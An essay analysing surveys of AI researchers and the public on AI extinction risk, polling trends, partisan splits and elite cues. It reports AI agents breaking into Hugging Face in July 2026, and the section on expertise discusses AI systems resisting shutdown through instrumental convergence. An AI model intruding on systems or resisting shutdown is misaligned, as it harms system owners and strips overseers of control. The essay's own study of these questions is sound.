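AI Impacts, the group that tested eleven arguments on the public, has also surveyed machine-learning authors since 2016. Its October 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 authors, 15% of those it reached. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

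AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three versions of this question, including one with a limit of 100 years. It also asked every researcher for the chance of "extremely bad outcomes", such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for all of these questions except one, which had a median of 10%. That question asked about a narrower event, in which the catastrophe happens because humans can't control advanced AI. Researchers as a group therefore committed the same conjunction fallacy as YouGov's respondents.

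Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The similar medians show that no single phrase produced the result, but his complaint was about the survey as a whole. If other sceptics also declined, the published estimates are too high.

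AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes them. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied, leaving 1,580 people after the researchers removed those invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median estimate rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

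The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many researchers give round numbers, such as exactly 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, had already given at least 10%.

Dietterich's worry applies to this edition too. If researchers who put the risk below 10% were half as likely to reply as the others, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 34%, not 51%. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, so they predate the rogue agents of summer 2026.

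The researchers disagree a great deal among themselves. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is roughly right about the size of the risk, but a parent could still learn from the answers that most of the researchers who replied didn't treat the danger as negligible.

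### How 73% and 5% can both be true

About 73% of Americans are concerned about AI threatening human survival, while AI researchers put the risk at 5%. The first figure is a share of people. The second is a probability, the middle estimate when the researchers' answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A single group could produce both figures, so the gap between them doesn't show that the public is hysterical or that the researchers are complacent. The ten invented respondents below each estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, then say whether they are concerned.

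| Respondent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Concerned? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the ten people are concerned, so a pollster would report 70%. The two middle estimates are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The estimates add up to 124, so the mean is 12.4%. If J's estimate rose from 50% to 95%, the mean would rise to 16.9%, but the median and the share concerned would stay the same. A few very high estimates explain why the mean in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was more than three times the median.

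Nobody in the table thinks extinction is more likely than not, but people can be concerned without thinking so. D is concerned about a 2% chance, which is reasonable when everyone could die. Readers could easily misread "the median estimate is 5%" as meaning that 5% of people expect extinction.

### Forecasters, experts and the public on similar questions

Expert and public estimates can be compared if the questions are about roughly the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel that comes close to meeting this condition. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public considered the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population.

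Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports the estimates that the institute collected from experts and superforecasters in late spring 2026. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid progress in AI. Much of the disagreement between experts may therefore be about how fast AI will improve. The table puts these figures beside AI Impacts' and Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans.

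| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Machine-learning authors, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.4% |
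| US adults | Extinction | 2100 | About 15% |

The American public gave the highest median to the least likely of the three events. That may not mean much, since Coleman's American participants put extinction from all causes combined at 5%, and people unused to probabilities sometimes say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Still, these figures provide no evidence that ordinary people think the danger is smaller than experts do.

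The public's worry probably doesn't come from expecting AI to advance especially fast. Portfolio reports that on the institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. If the same people also give higher odds of catastrophe than experts do, they either think less capable AI is enough to cause one, or haven't considered how their forecasts of progress affect the risk.

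Much higher expert figures usually refer to smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

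Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is more than five times the probability the institute's median expert gives for a much smaller disaster by 2050. Hubinger may know something about unreleased models that the panel doesn't, or he may be unusually pessimistic, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

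Researchers' answers, like the public's, depend on whether the question mentions extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. When they could name any concern, only 3% gave existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. Its sample and date differ from those of the AI Impacts survey, but the two results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake videos.

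Experts and the public rank the dangers of AI in a fairly similar order. When the latest AI Impacts survey gave researchers a list of concerns, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Participants in the Clearer Thinking survey also put misinformation near the top.

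### Benefits, jobs and regulation

Experts and the public differ much more about how AI will affect people if it doesn't kill them. An April 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of about 1,000 American AI experts with those of more than 5,000 US adults. As Portfolio notes, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the adults. Similarly, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their work. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, at 64% compared with 39% of experts.

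The researchers O'Donovan surveyed were similarly hopeful. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought it had more risks than benefits. When Gallup offered the American public a similar middle option in 2026, 39% said AI did more harm than good. But the researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and Pew and AI Impacts also surveyed their experts that year, so experts may have become less hopeful since.

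In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Experts and the public therefore differ less over how large the danger is than over whether AI is likely to bring benefits. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI can reasonably tolerate less risk from it than someone who makes a living from it.

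Experts and the public agreed about regulation. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they were divided on what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

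Researchers' opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If those researchers resemble the ones AI Impacts surveyed, their views are now closer to those of the American public, 64% of whom told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But someone can favour slowing "frontier" development while wanting the rest of the field to speed up, so part of the change may come from the wording.

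### Whether knowing more makes experts more worried

Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of the safety programme that funded the survey. About 10% replied.

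Field's survey measured familiarity with concepts such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

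The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible, because a researcher who thinks of AI as ordinary software will assume that the off switch works. She may trust it less once she considers that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

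But worry could also come first. A researcher who already fears AI will read about the danger and learn the terms that way. The recruitment makes this more of a problem, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who want to work on such risks. There were very few of them (the published averages fit a group of seven), but they were very worried and knew the vocabulary, and a handful of such people could account for much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. They probably don't account for the whole gap over the off switch. Assuming all seven knew of scalable oversight, roughly a fifth of the other people familiar with it agreed, which is still well below 41%.

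An experiment within the survey gave some evidence on which comes first. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, all warning about technology, or a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches far less than studying a field. The Harvard event, where newcomers raised their estimates most, supports the learning explanation somewhat better, though it had no control group. Each explanation is probably true of some researchers.

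Understanding an idea may also matter more than knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents had at best heard of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed with much the same idea, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Academics and industry staff scored almost as high on that statement as safety researchers. Evidently, people who haven't read the literature can still see why a machine might resist being switched off. This gives the claim about understanding some support, at least for people with technical training.

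The most concerned respondents in the survey were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could therefore argue that some experts are afraid because they know less about engineering, just as others may be calm because they know less about safety research.

### Whether some researchers would accept replacement

Critics of the AI industry sometimes charge that a significant minority of AI researchers would not mind human extinction if flourishing AI systems took over. If this is true, these researchers could give the same probability of extinction as a worried parent but regard that outcome as progress.

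Some people openly defend a view like this. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that succession from humans to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. On the most sympathetic version of this view, AI systems would be humanity's descendants, and parents don't usually think it a tragedy when their children surpass and outlive them. If people value knowledge, beauty and happiness, the argument goes, they should be glad for these to continue in more capable minds, and insisting that those minds be human is a prejudice about what bodies are made of. Barnett's suggestion that AI might build a flourishing civilisation of its own relies on a similar idea.

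People can hold this view without wanting anybody killed. They might welcome a future in which humans dwindle peacefully over centuries while their AI successors prosper, but be horrified by a massacre in 2035. Critics often conflate the two. Others would accept some risk of extinction in return for cures and longer lives, as in Bostrom's surgery example, because they judge the odds to be worth it, not because they want to be replaced.

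The parent has a good answer to the comparison with children. Parents want their children to outlive them, not to replace the neighbours' children. Like Barnett's critics, she can also doubt whether the lives of such AIs would have any value.

No published survey seems to have measured how many researchers would welcome AIs replacing people. AI Impacts asked how likely extinction is and how much concern various scenarios deserve. Neither question would identify someone who welcomes replacement, since she could think it likely and still be as unconcerned as a colleague who thinks it will never happen. The closest of Field's statements was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare "that we should care about", and 57% of respondents agreed. But someone can care about AIs' welfare without wanting them to replace people.

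Even if surveys found such a minority, it might not set researchers apart. In Coleman's surveys, up to a tenth of ordinary people said that human extinction within a century would be good, presumably for other reasons, such as the harm humans do to animals. To show a real difference in values, someone would have to ask both groups the same question about AI successors. Who holds the view might also matter more than how many do. A view held by 3% of NeurIPS authors could do a great deal of harm if those authors ran a leading laboratory, but would do little if they studied medical imaging.

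Several company researchers who give high estimates share the parent's values. Hubinger expressed alarm in his warning about AI killing all humans. SMARTmania reports that in Palisade's interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, members of safety teams were overrepresented, and a researcher who looked forward to humanity's replacement would have had little reason to give a filmed interview.

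## Whether the public takes its worry from elites

Palisade's interviews let the public hear what researchers inside AI laboratories fear. If the public worries because of warnings like these, the forum commenter was wrong to picture parents who see the danger for themselves. Some critics add that the people giving the warnings took their ideas from effective altruists and longtermists. Ordinary people would then depend on philosophy after all, because they would be repeating, at third hand, the conclusions of philosophy they had not read.

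It is possible to accept that the public follows prominent people and still deny that those people follow longtermists.

### Zaller's account of public opinion

An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician, expert or executive that people use to form an opinion. The best-known account of how these cues work is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller. He argued that most people accept some messages from the news, reject others, and answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind first rather than a finished opinion. Someone polled the day after seeing a report about rogue AI will probably sound more worried than they would in a month with little AI news, even if they learned nothing new from it.

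In Zaller's model, the chance that a message changes someone's mind equals the chance that she receives it times the chance that she then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at noticing which ones come from the other side.

When party leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely end up furthest apart. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a Democratic senator warns about AI. A conservative who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing the warning and, because he doesn't notice who gave it, an 80% chance of accepting it if he hears it, so his chance of changing his mind is 8%. For a conservative who follows the news a little, the figures are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. A conservative who watches political television every night has a 90% chance of hearing the warning but only a 10% chance of accepting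 it, which gives 9%. Liberals who hear it accept it 80% of the time however closely they follow politics, so a liberal who watches every night has a 72% chance of changing her mind. When leaders agree, attentive people in both parties move the same way. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War.

If people take their worry about AGI from elites, it should rise after prominent warnings, fade when the warnings stop, and split by party once politicians take sides. If the worry comes from love of family, there is no reason to expect a party split, since Republicans love their children as much as Democrats do. If people are reacting to the technology itself, their worry should follow incidents and new products more closely than it follows speeches.

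### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. YouGov (2023) first asked Americans about AI ending the human race twelve days later, and 46% were concerned. The letter may have caused some of that concern. YouGov got the same result a week later when it repeated the question without first mentioning the letter, but this doesn't rule out the letter's influence, because people had still seen the news.

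YouGov had no earlier result for comparison. Monmouth University had asked a similar question that January, when just over half of Americans were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence, up from a little over four in ten in 2015. Monmouth's wording is milder than YouGov's, so comparing the two polls can't show whether the letter increased worry, but many people were worried before it appeared. They could have been following older cues, since Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI in 2014.

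On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If the statement had a lasting effect on the public, concern should have been higher that autumn. But YouGov (2023) found on 20 November that 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in April, while the share who were not very or not at all concerned had risen from 40% to 47%. Concern could have jumped in June and faded by November, which would mean the statement had a real but weak effect.

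YouGov has continued to ask this question. The table combines YouGov's releases with MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports the late 2024 survey, and YouGov (2025), which compares March and June 2025.

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
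| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, after the letter and the statement had dropped out of the news. This fits Zaller's view that people answer from what they have heard recently. But more than a third of Americans were still concerned after a long period without a comparably prominent warning, so new warnings can't be the only thing sustaining concern. By June 2025 concern had regained most of the lost ten points, and no single event or statement obviously explains the recovery. Most of these samples had only about 1,100 people, so part of the change between any two consecutive polls could be chance.

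MarketingProfs also reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Zaller would expect this, because people who follow AI hear more warnings about it. They may also have seen what the technology can do, and the surveys can't separate these two explanations.

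### What happened before the September 2026 polls

The order of events is clearer in 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports, and claimed that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading companies to cooperate in slowing down. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

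Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day and finished on 15 September, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that on the last of those days, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a forum in Washington where speakers demanded a tougher response to AI. Americans had probably heard more warnings, from more directions, by those three days than at almost any other time. Some of the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity might have answered differently in May.

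No published poll seems to have asked Americans Public First's question before July, so there is no directly comparable earlier figure. The closest are YouGov's 45% in April and the 27% of voters who told The Argument around the start of June that extinction was likely. Both show that the worry was already common before the attack on Hugging Face and before Coxon and Amodei spoke. General worry about AI had also been growing. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

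The autumn polls can't separate the effect of the July attack from the effect of the September warnings, because everyone interviewed in September had lived through both. Even a poll in August would not have separated them cleanly. Hardly anyone can see what an AI agent does on somebody else's servers, so people learned of the attack from companies, journalists and outside investigators, who also told them how seriously to take it. Still, Engagious's focus groups suggest that a report of something that has happened may persuade people who ignore a prediction.

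People in Britain were worried too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* covers British opinion after a week of warnings that September. British voters have no reason to follow Sanders or Trump, so American party loyalty can't explain their worry. But the warnings from American companies also reached them, and the British results separate the effect of warnings from the effect of events no better than the American results do.

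### Liberals, conservatives and President Trump

The strongest evidence that the public takes its worry from elites is the split between liberals and conservatives. In YouGov's polling, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, even if YouGov interviewed only a couple of hundred liberals each time.

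In mid-September, President Trump said he saw no threat in AI, while his Democratic opponents called for tighter control, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Sanders had proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea, saying America should lead the AI race, Blaze Media reports. He also opposed slowing development because China might gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Liberals who trusted their own side's politicians therefore heard mostly alarm, while conservatives heard the president play the danger down and Bannon and Musk play it up. Under Zaller's account, liberals should have become more worried and conservatives' views should have changed little, which is what YouGov found.

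But much of the split predates those statements. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) uses a survey from June, before the Hugging Face attack. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited |
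|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties. Chatbots had just become popular, and neither party had yet made AI its issue. Since then the parties have moved in opposite directions, mostly because of people at the ideological extremes. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics more closely than moderates, so this also looks like Zaller's pattern for periods when leaders disagree.

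If cues caused the split, they must have started well before September 2026. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration. Democrats' concern did not rise between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys but rose by five points in each of the next two years.

As late as the spring, Democrats and Republicans differed little in their concern about extinction itself. In YouGov's survey from around the start of April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Independents were less concerned, at 38%, and more of them weren't sure (22%, compared with 12% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans). Independents follow politics less on average, so they probably hear fewer warnings. If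 so, the spring results resemble Zaller's pattern for when leaders agree, with attentive people in both parties more worried than everyone else.

YouGov's April figures are for parties and its later ones are for ideologies, so comparing them doesn't establish that the split over extinction opened between April and September. Liberals are more worried than Democrats as a whole, by seven points in Pew's June survey. If the difference was the same on YouGov's question, about 59% of liberals were already concerned in April, and the events of the summer and autumn added only about two points to reach 61%. This calculation is rough because it applies a difference from one question to another, but it is a reason to hesitate before crediting the September warnings with the rise among liberals.

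Partisan gaps that September also depended heavily on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. A CBS News poll a day later found that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Some Republicans seem willing to say that AI might destroy humanity but reluctant to call its risks very serious. This makes more sense if they hear "AI risks" as a phrase Democrats use to ask for regulation than if they have thought the question through.

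Most of Trump's voters did not adopt his view that there is no threat, and 44% of his voters favoured a pause in AI development even though he opposed one. His opinion is evidently not enough to determine theirs. In the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

Another possible explanation for the rise among liberals is that they came to dislike AI for different reasons and the dislike spread. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, according to Pew, while Republicans' views hardly changed. In an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with four in ten Republicans. Someone angry about power plants and layoffs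 may tick "very concerned" when a pollster mentions the end of humanity, mainly to object to AI.

Another explanation is that people trust a dangerous technology less when the other party is in charge. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats are more worried under Trump. A Democrat who thinks the president will let companies do as they like has reason to think a catastrophe more likely, even if no politician says so. Pollsters could distinguish this from cue-taking by surveying the same people before and after a change of president. If a Democratic president kept warning about AI but Democratic voters became less worried, distrust of the government would explain their earlier worry better than cues would.

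### The charge against longtermists

Several critics argue that longtermism shaped the debate about AI and extinction. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a post on a British Medical Journal blog, write that AI "doomsayers" often appeal to effective altruism and longtermism to support their claims. They think talk of catastrophe "sells too well", makes present harms such as biased algorithms look trivial, and steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats. They would rather begin with the power of the technology companies and the people whom AI already harms.

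Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They write that if any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, the probability stops mattering. They also point out that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so not everyone in the industry profits from or agrees with warnings of doom.

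The Pascal comparison is a good objection to the "fanatical" longtermism that zdgroff worried about, but a poor one to a parent who thinks the chance is 5%, since nobody calls worrying about a 5% chance of death a wager. Richards and colleagues think the chance is far smaller, which is a disagreement about facts, not longtermism. They argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, build chips and run power stations, and that an AI could not do without us until the economy needed no workers.

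The critics are right that effective altruists paid for much of the early work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, $55 million to Georgetown University in 2019 to start a centre on security and technology, and about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction the following spring. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Some of the research on public opinion, including Rethink Priorities' work, comes from the same circle. Without this money, there would have been fewer safety researchers to quote in 2023, and the statement would probably not have been written.

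Other prominent people became concerned for different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He said that progress in AI models had changed his mind about how soon they might surpass people.

It is also much harder to show that the warnings produced the public's worry than that effective altruists funded them. Groups the movement funded kept publishing through 2023 and 2024, yet public concern fell to 36%. After YouGov's polls of April 2023, 80,000 Hours called the 46% "surprisingly high" in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* and wondered whether it could stop worrying about sounding like science fiction. People can influence the public without noticing, so this surprise proves little, but the organisation had spent years trying to explain the risk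 and evidently didn't think it had already persuaded nearly half the country.

The public's other fears also suggest that it did not learn to think about extinction from effective altruists. 80,000 Hours put AI and pandemics at the top of its list of problems and thought climate change unlikely to cause extinction, whereas Americans put nuclear weapons and world war first and were about as concerned about climate change as about pandemics.

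The most worried groups are not those most likely to have encountered the movement, whose members are mostly white and university-educated. In YouGov's survey of April 2026, 14% of white Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic Americans. Among people with degrees the figure was 14%, compared with 20% among those without. The Black and Hispanic samples had only about 150 people each, so their exact figures are uncertain. Ideas from a seminar can also reach people through television, even if they have never heard of the seminar, but graduates should then be at least as likely as others to hear them.

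The fear is much older than effective altruism, which got its name in 2011. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", opened in Prague in 1921 and ends with the robots having killed almost everyone. The computing pioneer Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, we should at some stage expect them "to take control". In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that people cannot interfere with once they have started. He advised us to be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. This is very close to the problem that safety researchers now describe, and neither man's warning relied on the trillions of people who might live in the future.

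Most people have never read Turing or Wiener, but many have seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *The Terminator*. Richards and colleagues themselves begin with Hollywood, and attribute the "frenzy of concern" to the release of ChatGPT. The public more plausibly got the idea from films and ChatGPT than from philosophy seminars in Oxford. This account is not flattering, since screenwriters have less reason than longtermists to get the facts right.

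### Warnings from people the public distrusts

Elite cues are supposed to work through trust, but a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies and 3% had a lot. If people accepted warnings only from those they trusted, Amodei and Altman would have frightened few people.

People can distrust someone in general but believe him on a particular point. A tobacco executive who says that cigarettes cause cancer is more convincing than one who says they don't, because the admission costs him money. An AI executive who says that his product might kill everyone seems to be in the same position. Only 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, though cynics say that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is.

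Distrust can also add to the worry. A person who hears that AI might escape control and thinks the people in charge are greedy or careless will expect a worse outcome than someone who admires them. In making the accusation, Coxon asked people to worry about both the technology and the company. Zaller's model does not easily account for people who believe part of what a developer says about AI and become more afraid because he is building it.

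An opinion piece published in Dossier after the midterms blames Amodei for the public's mood. Its writer, who is "unapologetically pro-AI", thinks executives who warn of disaster on television and then go back to building AI have taught Americans to distrust both them and the technology. The writer also thinks voters rejected "Dario's creepy brand" of AI. The piece cites a July Gallup survey in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But that survey came before Amodei's September essay, and people can expect to lose their jobs without having heard of him. One reader replied that the average person worries about work, not the end of humanity, and many parents told other pollsters much the same.

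### Where a belief comes from and why it matters to someone

Suppose a chemist tells a father that his water pipes contain lead. The father had no idea and could not have found out by looking, so his belief comes entirely from an expert. But he rips out the pipes because he loves his daughter, and nobody had to teach him to love her. This would be true even if the chemist were a strict utilitarian who studied lead because he calculated that it would do the most good, or if a utilitarian foundation paid for the tests.

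Kinder's fear had the same structure, since she learned of the danger from AI insiders and was frightened for her children. The claim about motives is about why people care, so learning that they got the facts from elites, even longtermist ones, does not refute it. The commenter's phrase "come to understand" is less accurate, because most worried people have not worked out the danger for themselves. They have heard that it exists from people they believe, or half believe.

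Whether a belief is reasonable depends heavily on where it came from. If the chemist's foundation had funded only laboratories that expected to find lead, the father should want a second test. Someone who worries about AGI because experts do has a similar reason to ask who funded those experts and whether others without that funding agree, although the funding can't show that the experts' claim is false. Some others do agree. Machine-learning researchers at large gave a median risk of 5% to 10%, although many declined to answer.

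Some people may take from elites both the belief that AI is dangerous and their reason for caring about it. A man may say he is very concerned about AI because people on his side say it is dangerous, and because it annoys him that the president disagrees. If his party changed its mind, he would change his. His worry needs no moral theory, but it also has little to do with his children. The rise in concern among liberals since 2023 probably includes some people like him, along with others who heard a warning from a politician they trusted and then thought of someone they loved. Pollsters could begin to tell them apart by asking worried people whether they would still worry if their party's leaders said the danger had passed.
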